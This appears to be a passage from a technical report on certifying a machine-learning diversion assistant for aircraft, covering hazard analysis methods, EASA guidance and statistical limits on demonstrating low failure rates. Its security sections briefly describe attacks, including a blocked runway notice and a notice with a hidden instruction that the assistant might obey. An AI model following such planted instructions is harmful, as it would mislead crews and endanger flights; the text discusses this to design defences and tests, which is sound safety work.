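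The fault tree in the study of the no-entry sign alert connects the loss of the alert to missed detections by the network and assigns them a share of the safety target. Software examines 12 successive results from the network and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive. The earlier study treated this step as part of the braking controller, whereas Pai includes it in the learned component. With Pai's boundary, missing the sign in one picture is an internal error, and the component fails only if it does not confirm the sign. Two teams can therefore list different failure modes for the same equipment, depending on where they set the component's boundary.

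*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also keeps the traditional order of work. The hazard assessment and fault tree set the learned function's assurance level and permitted probability of failure, and engineers then have to show that the function meets both. The approach is easier to apply in the paper because the learned function is a small part of a larger system and doesn't directly operate the aircraft's controls. The diversion assistant doesn't operate the controls either, but its two learned models perform most of the airport selection, so a large part of its fault tree depends on events whose probabilities engineers can estimate only by testing the models.

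## Hazard analysis of the whole control loop

Failure mode tables and fault trees mainly identify parts that can fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also identifies accidents that can happen when every part does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register the landing. A protection meant to stop pilots from opening the thrust reversers in the air therefore kept them shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and added engine power to stop sooner. The power pushed the aircraft forward instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

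Leveson and Thomas treat such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. In Moscow the pilots' process model was wrong because they thought the reversers were open. STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them.

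### Losses and hazards

For the diversion assistant, the losses to prevent are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Three hazards cover a diversion:

- H1: The aircraft is on its way to an airport where it can't land safely.
- H2: The aircraft has too little fuel to reach a suitable airport.
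- H3: The aircraft comes too close to terrain or another aircraft.

A wrong ranking is a hazard under EASA's definition, but in this analysis it is only a possible cause of H1 or H2. That way, analysts also consider causes other than the assistant's errors, such as a crew running short of fuel because they waited too long to ask. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H2, the constraint is that the aircraft must always have enough fuel to reach a suitable airport.

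### The control structure

In the handbook's diagrams, each controller appears above what it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. The table gives the same information for a diversion.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Crew | Headings, altitudes, route clearances | Radar position, readbacks, crew reports |
| Dispatcher | Crew | New flight plan, proposal to divert | Position and fuel reports, crew messages |
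| Crew | Aircraft | Route, speed, flaps and landing gear | Instruments, the view outside, the assistant's ranking |
| Crew | Assistant | Request for a ranking, switching it off | Ranking, explanation, alerts |

Drawing the control structure can reveal gaps before the analysis continues. For example, the crew enter the new route in the flight computer, but the assistant's inputs do not include the airport they chose.

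### Advice as feedback or as a control action

The table treats the ranking as feedback to the crew, but an analyst could also treat it as a control action. The crew can reject the ranking, but that doesn't make it feedback, because STPA does not assume that control actions are obeyed. An air traffic controller's instruction is still a control action even though pilots can disobey it when safety requires. Leveson and Thomas use authority, goals and supervision to distinguish control from feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency makes the controller respond but has no authority over the controller, so the declaration is feedback. By this test, the ranking is also feedback. The dispatcher's proposal to divert is closer to control, because the dispatcher follows the flight and shares responsibility for it.

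If the analyst treats the ranking as feedback, the unsafe action is the crew diverting to Alder while its long runway is closed. The analyst then has to ask why the crew believed Alder was suitable. The reasons may include the ranking itself, the weather display, a message from the dispatcher and how the pilots read the explanation. The drawback is that the analyst doesn't list unsafe actions for the assistant. Late or missing advice comes up only in the last step, and only if the analyst considers every way feedback can go wrong.

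Treating the ranking as a control action makes the analyst examine the assistant's output systematically and leads directly to requirements for it. But this places the assistant above the crew in the diagram, as if it had authority over them. The analyst could then see the crew as a mechanism that carries out the advice, and overlook what the crew know from other sources.

According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing a control action with feedback usually makes little difference, because the analyst finds the same scenarios one step later, when examining feedback. That is true only if the analyst does the later step with equal care. For an assistant that only advises, it is probably safest to draw the ranking as feedback and still check it against the four types of unsafe action. If a later version loads the route into the flight computer, that command is a control action and needs its own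 entry.

### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies each of them to the crew's decision and to the advice.

| Type | Crew: diverting to an airport | Assistant: showing a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | They keep circling when more delay would put every suitable airport out of reach (H2) | No ranking appears when the crew must leave within minutes (H2) |
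| Provided | They divert to Alder while its long runway is closed (H1) | Alder ranks first while its long runway is closed (H1) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | They turn towards Birch before the controller has cleared the route (H3) | The ranking appears after Birch has gone out of reach (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | They continue to Cedar after fog has closed in there (H1) | An old ranking stays on the screen after fog has closed in at Cedar (H1) |

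Each entry needs a context, because diverting to Alder is safe when the long runway is open. The context has to be the actual conditions, not what the crew believe, because a false belief is a cause and belongs in the next step. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the checker that should catch a closed runway may fail.

### From scenarios to requirements

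To find scenarios, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe action, such as the crew continuing to Cedar despite the fog. The assistant had ranked Birch first and Cedar second, and the crew chose Cedar because the airline has mechanics there. Fifteen minutes later, a new weather report gives fog at Cedar. The assistant would now leave Cedar off its list, but the crew are preparing to land and don't ask for an updated one. The data link, both models and the crew have done what the designers and procedures required, but the crew's information is out of date because the design does not include the feedback they needed.

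The first requirement is therefore that the assistant must receive the crew's chosen airport as an input, keep checking it until landing, and alert the crew if the airport stops meeting a company limit. The table lists four more requirements.

| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Birch and Cedar have nearly equal scores. A new wind report swaps them while the pilots are talking, so "the first one" means Birch to one pilot and Cedar to the other. | The displayed order must not change until the crew accept an update. An airport that becomes unsuitable must get a warning at once. |
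| The dispatcher hears by telephone that Birch's fire service is closing early, but can't see that the crew have chosen Birch. | The dispatcher must see the ranking and the crew's choice, and must be able to attach a warning to an airport. |
| The crew choose Birch but enter the code of an airport with a similar name. | The assistant must show the code that the flight computer uses, and alert the crew if the destination they enter differs from their choice. |
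| An attacker blocks the notice that closes Alder's long runway and lets all other notices through. | The NOTAM service must number and sign its updates. If a number is missing, the assistant must mark the runways as unconfirmed until the update arrives. |

The wrong airport code is an example of a second kind of scenario, in which the crew decide correctly but the aircraft does not do what they intended.

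The blocked-notice scenario comes from applying STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. The steps are the same, but for each path in the control structure the analyst also asks whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose the information on that path. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) adds that analysts must identify the technologies in each component, such as its protocols and operating system. A check on the age of the database would miss the blocked notice, because other updates keep arriving. Blocking a notice is also not among the attacks EASA names as examples, which are evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks.

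New requirements can create new routes for an attacker, so the analyst has to repeat the steps. The dispatcher's warnings would travel over a data link, and an attacker could forge a warning to steer the crew away from Birch. A warning should therefore leave Birch on the list, and the crew should confirm the warning by voice if they have time.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim in the handbook that STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods did in every evaluation, as well as many others, and that it took much less time and cost much less money. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

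Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. One researcher had applied STPA in an earlier study, and another applied FMEA without reviewing those results. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found another 9, and FMEA alone found another 8. The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about the same time. Because each method had only one analyst, the study can't show whether the differences come from the methods or the analysts.

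Nobody had a complete list of the system's hazards either, but the overlap allows a rough estimate of how many both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, from the overlap between two catches. If each method found hazards independently of the other, the total would be about

21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36

Together, the two analyses found 30 different hazards, and both would have missed an estimated five or six more. The number missed is probably higher, because obvious hazards are easy to find with either method, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

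In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or the collision avoidance system TCAS. They measured the number of software safety requirements found.

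| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found ("recall") | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The groups using STPA found the most but took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about the effort required. Per minute, they found only about a tenth more than the groups using FMEA. Each session had a two-hour limit, so some STPA groups may have run out of time.

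Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements each method found by the total that all three methods reported, rather than by the length of a complete list. The three figures add up to exactly 1, so the total must count duplicates more than once, unless no two methods ever found the same requirement. The figures then show each method's share of the output and don't measure what all three missed. The groups also submitted joint lists, so each method's result rests on three lists by students with little experience of safety analysis.

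Other comparisons favour STPA but also have weaknesses. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a mailing-list thread, quotes an MIT report that reworked the wheel-brake example in the aviation standard ARP 4761. STPA found hazards that the standard's process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin (2014), replying in the thread, accepted that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. Sulaman and colleagues cite an air traffic study in which STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses of a procedure for changing altitude over oceans. They also point out that people who developed STPA carried out or took part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional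 hazard analysis for finding the requirements of systems with a lot of interacting software.

A better test would compare the causes each method predicts with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls such studies difficult in practice. Studying diversions this way would be even harder because an airline has so few of them.

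### Learned systems

Plain STPA treats a learned model as one box in the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which also models the development process and the separate machine-learning functions inside the box. In the paper's own comparison, plain STPA missed some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, which is unsurprising because DeepSTPA models more control actions. DeepSTPA also took longer and was more complex. For the diversion assistant, the extra steps could show that nobody is responsible for checking how many night flights the training data contain.

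*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to models that learn by trial and error to control a machine. These models issue commands, so the difficulty with advice does not arise. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) is more relevant to the cockpit because it looks for unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. Its measures include better interfaces, time limits and confirmation steps, which are similar to the requirements for the diversion assistant.

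*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to the system around a model instead of the model's internal workings. It argues that the resulting loss scenarios could inform risk assessments better than an unstructured hazard analysis would.

### Objections and replies

STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't show that a hazardous failure occurs less than once in 10 million flight hours. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. They add that even hardware estimates can be misleading, citing a manufacturer that predicted its aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, before two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This is a good argument against inventing numbers, but it is weaker against measurement, because developers can test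 how often the ranking model errs on a given mix of flights, and a certification case needs that figure.

Without probabilities, developers also have less information for deciding which scenario to address first. They can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but most of the diversion scenarios lead to the same two losses. Berger's *STPA Guide* offers optional extensions to the method and draws on the risk priority number from FMEA, which multiplies severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each usually on a short scale. This number can be misleading for attacks. In the car study by Sulaman and colleagues, a software defect in the switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while an attacker posing as a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. The attack was just as severe but scored lower mainly because the analyst rated it as very improbable, although an attacker can choose when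 to act.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the contexts, which analysts must think of themselves. For example, "They divert to Birch after the fire service has shrunk for the night" fits the second type, but someone still has to think of fire services. Training can help. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a course with about 40 hours of practical instruction, after which participants must meet 25 criteria on a real system. A team that includes a pilot, a dispatcher and a controller would probably think of more contexts than a team of engineers.

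Another complaint is that the analysis has no natural end, because every cause has causes of its own. Advocates of STPA answer that an analyst can stop once an effective remedy is available. For example, if the assistant marks runways as unconfirmed whenever an update is missing, the analyst need not find every way an update can go missing. This limits how far the team must trace each cause, but the team still has no rule for deciding when it has considered enough contexts.

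It is unclear how much credit an aviation authority would give an applicant for using STPA. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* criticises ARP 4761 as too limited for modern software, but describes it as the current process for certifying aircraft. Developers can avoid the problem by using STPA in addition to the analyses the authority expects. Engineers can implement and test the five requirements for the diversion assistant like any others, however the team arrived at them. The car industry offers a precedent, since *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists STPA alongside fault trees and FMEA.

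### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions about a learned adviser, and none of them measures how often the model is wrong.

| Question | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How severe would missing, false or late advice be? | Functional hazard assessment | How the advice could go wrong |
| What happens if one part gives a wrong output, and who would notice? | FMEA | Combinations of failures, and accidents without a failure |
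| Which combinations of failures get bad advice past the checks? | Fault tree analysis | How likely the model's errors are, unless tests supply the figures |
| How could people and equipment that work as specified still cause an accident? | STPA | How likely each scenario is |
| Where could an attacker forge, change or block information? | STPA-Sec | How hard the attack would be |
| Which steps in collecting data or training could cause errors? | DeepSTPA | Whether the finished model makes those errors |
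| Which operating conditions expose the model's limits? | Search for triggering conditions, as in ISO 21448 | Conditions that nobody has thought of or met |

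## From test results to failure probabilities

The fault tree for the diversion assistant includes an event for bad choices by the ranking model but gives no probability for it. That probability can only come from tests, which measure wrong answers per query. A safety assessment needs a rate of failures per flight hour that also holds for flights the tests did not cover.

### Errors per query and per flight hour

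Converting one into the other takes a single multiplication:

errors per flight hour = queries per flight hour × errors per query

Suppose crews ask the assistant for advice once in 500 flight hours, and it ranks an unsuitable airport first in 1 of 1,000 queries. The rate of wrong answers is then 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That is within the target of about 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition, but 20 times too high for a hazardous one. A fleet flying three million hours a year would send 6,000 queries and get six wrong answers.

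The figure is low mainly because crews seldom consult the assistant. When they do, the chance of bad advice is still 1 in 1,000, and they are probably in poor weather with fuel running down. If the airline told crews to consult the assistant every two hours as a precaution, the rate would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁴ with the same model, although most of the extra wrong answers would be harmless because the aircraft would not be diverting. Engineers therefore have to specify which queries they are counting.

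The figure also gives every wrong ranking the same weight, whether or not the crew would notice it and however short the runway is. It leaves out late and missing advice, failures of the screen or data link, and attacks. It is calculated as if the 1 in 1,000 were exact, but that is an estimate from a limited number of tests.

Pai instead starts from a target and derives a requirement for the model. The target for the no-entry sign alert is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the system fails to confirm because the network missed them. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. According to the paper, current guidance does not explain how to derive valid requirements for a model from such a target.

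### EASA's nine steps

Issue 02 of the concept paper gives two expected means of compliance for estimating failure probabilities from test results. Under MOC SA-01-7, performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability if the safety assessment needs numbers. Under MOC SA-01-8, developers add a margin because the model may perform worse in service than in development. EASA notes that engineers already have to allow for uncertain failure rates in conventional parts without compromising safety.

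EASA illustrates both with a nine-step example. The table applies the steps to the diversion assistant. We assume that the developers have excluded flights with little fuel, so false advice is at worst a major failure condition.

| Step | What the developers do | Diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the ordinary software before and after it | Notices, weather and aircraft state go in; three ranked airports come out |
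| 2 | List the failure modes | Missing, false, late, outdated and overconfident advice |
| 3 | Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds | An unsuitable airport ranks first in at most 5 of 1,000 queries |
| 4 | Turn each metric into a probability of the failure mode | 10 errors in 10,000 tests, or 0.1 percent |
| 5 | Estimate how much worse the model could do on unseen inputs, and set a margin | The error rate could be 0.17 percent |
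| 6 | Repeat the conversion with the margin | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour |
| 7 | Work out how later processing changes the probability | Ordinary code removes some unsuitable airports |
| 8 | Find regions of the design domain with unusually many errors, and add protections or limits | Five of the 10 errors occurred at night in snow |
| 9 | Write the safety requirements | At night in snow, list the open runways without a ranking |

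The threshold in step 3 comes from reversing the conversion. Multiplying 10⁻⁵ per flight hour by 500 hours per query gives 5 × 10⁻³ per query. If the margin in step 5 is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further to get a stronger guarantee, or changing the system around the model.

Step 7 is easy to get wrong because misses in successive pictures may not be independent. Suppose the network in Pai's example misses a sign in 10 percent of pictures, and the software needs six detections in 12 successive pictures to confirm it. If the misses were independent, the software would fail to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000, well within the target. But the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and must detect the sign from 85 metres. The pilot's reaction time and the braking use about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second at top speed for all 12 pictures, so they show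 the same sign in the same light. If 1 sign in 1,000 is so worn that the network misses it every time, the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, five times the target.

### The generalisation gap

The margin in step 5 depends on two error rates. The in-sample error E_in is the average over the n examples that the developers have. The out-of-sample error E_out is the average over everything the model could meet in service, weighted by how often it occurs:

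E_in = (1/n) Σ e(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

E_out = Σ P(x, y) · e(f(x), y)

generalisation gap = E_out − E_in

Here e is the score for a single answer. EASA wants the score to reflect the hazard, so the diversion assistant could get 1 if the first airport it suggests is unsuitable and 0 if that airport is usable, even if experienced pilots would have preferred another. Developers can calculate E_in exactly but can only estimate E_out.

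If the n examples are the training data, the gap can be very large. A model that had memorised 5,000 past diversions would have an in-sample error of zero and might be useless on the next one. One way to limit the gap is to count how many different models the training could have produced. With M possible models, the gap is at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

with probability 1 − δ. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the formula then limits the gap to about 33, or 3,300 percent, which says nothing about an error rate that can't exceed 100 percent.

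Researchers have proposed finer measures of complexity, some based on the size of the weights. EASA expected the MLEAP project to help refine this part of its guidance, but Galibert and colleagues found that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to choose between two models could pick the one that generalises worse.

### Hoeffding's bound

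The other approach is to test the finished model on examples that the developers kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far the error rate in such a test is likely to lie from the true one:

P(|E_test − E_out| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for t gives the margin at 95 percent confidence:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

For 10,000 test cases, t is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. If developers repeated the test many times with fresh cases, the measured rate would lie within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. Halving t takes four times as many cases.

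This margin is far too wide for a model with few errors. If the assistant gets 10 of 10,000 test diversions wrong, the bound allows an error rate as high as 1.5 percent, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, three times the target for a major failure condition. The margin is this wide because Hoeffding's formula has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where results vary most by chance. An exact calculation finds the highest error rate at which 10 or fewer errors would still occur 5 percent of the time, which is 0.17 percent, the figure in the table.

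Both calculations rest on the same assumptions, and diversions strain all of them:

- The test cases are independent. If the 10,000 cases came from 200 storms with 50 flights each, and flights in the same storm succeeded or failed together, there would really be only 200 cases. Hoeffding's margin would be 0.096.
- The cases come from the same mix of flights as those in service.
- The developers fixed the model before they saw the results. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. Choosing the best of 20 finished versions widens the margin from 0.014 to 0.018. If developers look up which cases failed and retrain the model to pass them, no such correction works, and they need new cases.
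- The answers that developers compare the model with are right. If pilots mislabelled 1 diversion in 100, a measured error rate near 1 percent may say more about the labels than about the model.

### When a test finds no errors

If a model gets n independent cases right, its error rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p at 95 percent confidence, and since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the limit is close to

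p ≤ 3/n

By the rule of three, developers need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes at most one error in 100,000 queries (10⁻⁵). A single failure raises the number to about 474,000. A model that only just meets the requirement would have a 5 percent chance of completing the 300,000 tests without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, its error rate would have to be nearly 30 times lower than required.

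The table applies this to the diversion assistant, assuming that it receives one query per 500 flight hours and that every wrong answer counts as a failure.

| Class | Target per flight hour | Errors allowed per query | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,000,000 |

An airline with 200 diversions a year would need three years to collect enough cases for the first row and 300 years for the second. Repeating old cases does not help, because running a frozen model 3,000 times on the same 100 diversions produces 300,000 results from only 100 distinct cases.

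Seldom-used systems need less testing than those that work continuously. A continuous system, such as collision avoidance, would need three billion failure-free hours to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take a fleet of a thousand aircraft a thousand years to fly.

### The case against very low rates

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about conventional software in 1993 and also rejected the usual ways around it. One way is to plot how failures become rarer as engineers correct faults and then extend the curve, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The curve would be even less reliable for a learned model, because retraining can change answers that were right before. Another way is to combine several independently written programs and multiply their failure rates. This is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that two programs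 almost never fail together takes as many tests as showing that one program almost never fails.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what a person should believe after a successful test. If every error rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next m queries all go well after n successes is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 right answers in a row, there is only about an even chance that the next 10,000 will all be right. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 190,000 right answers in a row. They concluded that a good development process or a good record with earlier products could not make up for the missing test evidence when the reliability claims were most extreme. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites them on the same difficulty in demonstrating failure rates between 10⁻⁵ and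 10⁻⁹.

In aviation, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, and according to Pai the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal to certify AI statistically, wrongly describes the software standard DO-178 as dictating such a probability. It then cites aviation as proof that software can meet such targets. Aviation is a precedent for trusting strictly developed software, but not for demonstrating 10⁻⁹ by testing it.

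### Prior evidence, service records and architecture

Conservative Bayesian inference aims to make better use of other evidence where testing is limited. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate before the test. Few assessors can defend so detailed a prior. In the conservative version, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the result using the worst prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the same caution to the statistical model itself. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure.

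Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the assistant's error rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and assumes nothing about how high it might be otherwise. Before any test, the chance of an error on the next query could be about 10 percent, because the assistant might always fail if its error rate is above 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 correct answers, a high error rate is no longer plausible, and the worst-case chance of an error on the next query falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor had started with only 50 percent confidence, it would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. The rule of three gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the same test, but that is an upper bound on the error rate at 95 percent confidence, not the chance of an error on the next query.

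Most of that gain comes from the assessor's initial confidence. For conventional software, that confidence can rest on traceable requirements and long experience with the process. Both are weaker for a learned model, and it is unclear what would justify 90 percent confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁵.

Service records provide evidence from real flights. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that investigators have attributed no commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that record only because the software did what its requirements specified. Evidence about any one assistant builds up slowly. The fleet that sends 6,000 queries a year would need 50 years to reach 300,000, and retraining the assistant would restart the count. Service records also miss bad advice that crews follow without trouble, such as advice to land on a runway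 that was too short in theory but dry that day.

Changing the system's architecture can reduce how much has to be proved about the model. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* finds that in a railway example and a car example, the error rates of learned models are far higher than the safety objectives allow. It then examines ways to lower them, including running different models side by side, monitoring, letting a model decline to give an output, and using repeated observations over time. Butler and Finelli's objection applies to several of these methods, because their benefit depends on errors not coinciding.

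For some systems, developers can avoid statistics altogether. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study simplified collision avoidance systems whose correct answers are already stored in large tables. They run a neural network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small extra table. In service, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. In the best designs, the network alone reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the combined system gave the right answer for all of them. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

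This is much stronger evidence than 10,000 random tests, but it covers only the points in the table. An aircraft is usually between two of them, and Christensen and colleagues note that agreement was proved over continuous regions instead for an earlier design. The diversion assistant has no such table. Experts could label one flight for each of the 16,384 combinations of conditions in its design domain, but two flights with the same combination may need different airports.

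### Averages that hide a dangerous region

EASA points out that the errors in its nine-step example are averages. The 10 errors in 10,000 test diversions show why that matters.

| Conditions | Test diversions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and snow | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| All others | 9,800 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The assistant is about 50 times more likely to give bad advice at night in snow than in other conditions. Only 200 cases cover night flights in snow, so the true rate of bad advice there could be as high as 5 percent. The low average rate across all conditions understates the risk to crews on those flights.

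The average error rate also depends on the mix of flights. At an airline in northern Norway, for example, a fifth of all diversions might happen at night in snow. Even if the error rate in each row of the table stayed the same, the overall rate there would be 0.54 percent, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. That is too high to meet the target for major failure conditions, which the same assistant would meet elsewhere.

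Searching for such regions in the test results can mislead developers. If they divide the 10,000 cases into groups of about 30, a single error gives a group an error rate of about 3 percent, even if the error fell there by chance. A dangerous group may also contain no errors, since 30 cases without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of about 10 percent. Developers should therefore name in advance the regions they suspect, as a pilot could name night and snow, and collect enough cases for each.

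### Attackers and changing conditions

A test estimates how often a random flight leads to an error. An attacker does not pick flights at random:

random flight: Σ P(x) · [f is wrong on x]

attacker: the maximum of [f is wrong on x] over every x within reach

The bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the example the sum is 0.001, but the maximum is 1 if the attacker can produce even one input that the model gets wrong. A notice with a hidden instruction may never occur in ordinary service, in which case P(x) is zero and the notice adds nothing to the sum. The assistant could pass 300,000 tests on genuine notices and still follow the hidden instruction in the first planted one. Tests with simulated attacks are worth doing, but their success rates apply only to the attacks that the testers tried.

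A change in conditions breaks Hoeffding's bound in a different way, because the test cases no longer come from the same distribution as the flights. A weaker guarantee survives:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + ½ Σ |P_new(x, y) − P_old(x, y)|

If 5 percent of queries now come from conditions that were absent from the tests, the last term is 0.05, and the error rate could rise from 0.1 percent to 5.1 percent. Converted to flight hours, the higher rate is ten times the major target. The actual rise will probably be smaller because the model may handle some of the new conditions well, but the old tests didn't measure this. EASA expects developers to repeat the initial analysis with data from service to see whether the safety margin has shrunk. The repeated analysis includes the number of queries per flight hour, which can change even if the model's error rate does not.

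### Simulated test data

A simulator could generate 300,000 diversions in less time than an airline takes to have ten. If the assistant made no errors in them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its error rate in the simulator. Whether that bound applies to real flights would depend on how closely the simulator matches them.

Developers can measure the agreement between simulated and real results by recreating real diversions in the simulator. Suppose they recreate 500, and the assistant's answer in the simulator is right exactly when its answer on the real data was right. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree in up to 0.6 percent of diversions. Even if all 300,000 simulated diversions went well, the assistant's real error rate could therefore still be about 0.6 percent, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Running more simulated diversions would not lower this limit, because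 it depends on the number of real cases.

Notices are harder to simulate than weather or fuel. Test notices written by a language model will probably use the wording such models handle best and contain few of the typing errors and local abbreviations found in real ones. Developers can avoid this problem by inserting real notices into simulated flights.

Simulation is more useful for studying rare conditions. Developers can set 5,000 of 10,000 simulated diversions at night in snow instead of 200, then weight that group at its real share of 2 percent when they calculate the average error rate. If the error rate for night diversions in snow is 2.5 percent, the larger sample reduces the uncertainty in that rate from about ±2.2 percentage points to ±0.4.

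Simulated failures are also easier to use than simulated successes. If the assistant ranks Alder first in a simulated snowstorm because it misread a runway report, engineers can look for real reports with the same wording and check whether it misreads those too. They can correct the fault without knowing how often such storms occur.

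## Independent checks and crew review

Pilots who know that Alder's long runway is closed won't divert there, even if the assistant ranks Alder first. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. That rule settles who is responsible for a diversion, but an assistant can still be unsafe under it, because crews may not stop every bad diversion.

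### The argument that the pilot decides

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

- The assistant only advises, and the pilots decide where to go.
- The pilots notice when the advice is wrong.
- They have enough time left to do something else.
- They have information that doesn't depend on the assistant.
- They are willing to act against the advice.

If all five are true, wrong advice can't cause a bad diversion. The first is true of any Level 1B assistant under EASA's definition. The other four are claims about people and equipment, and any of them can be false on a particular flight. Suppose each holds in 95 percent of the cases where the advice is wrong, independently of the others. All four then hold in 81 percent of those cases (0.95⁴), and the crew would follow the wrong advice in the other 19 percent.

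### Do crews notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A crew would make the first kind by diverting to Alder because it ranks first, and the second by missing the reduced fire cover at Birch.

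Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator, tracking a moving target and responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced the events. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed it 65 percent of the time.

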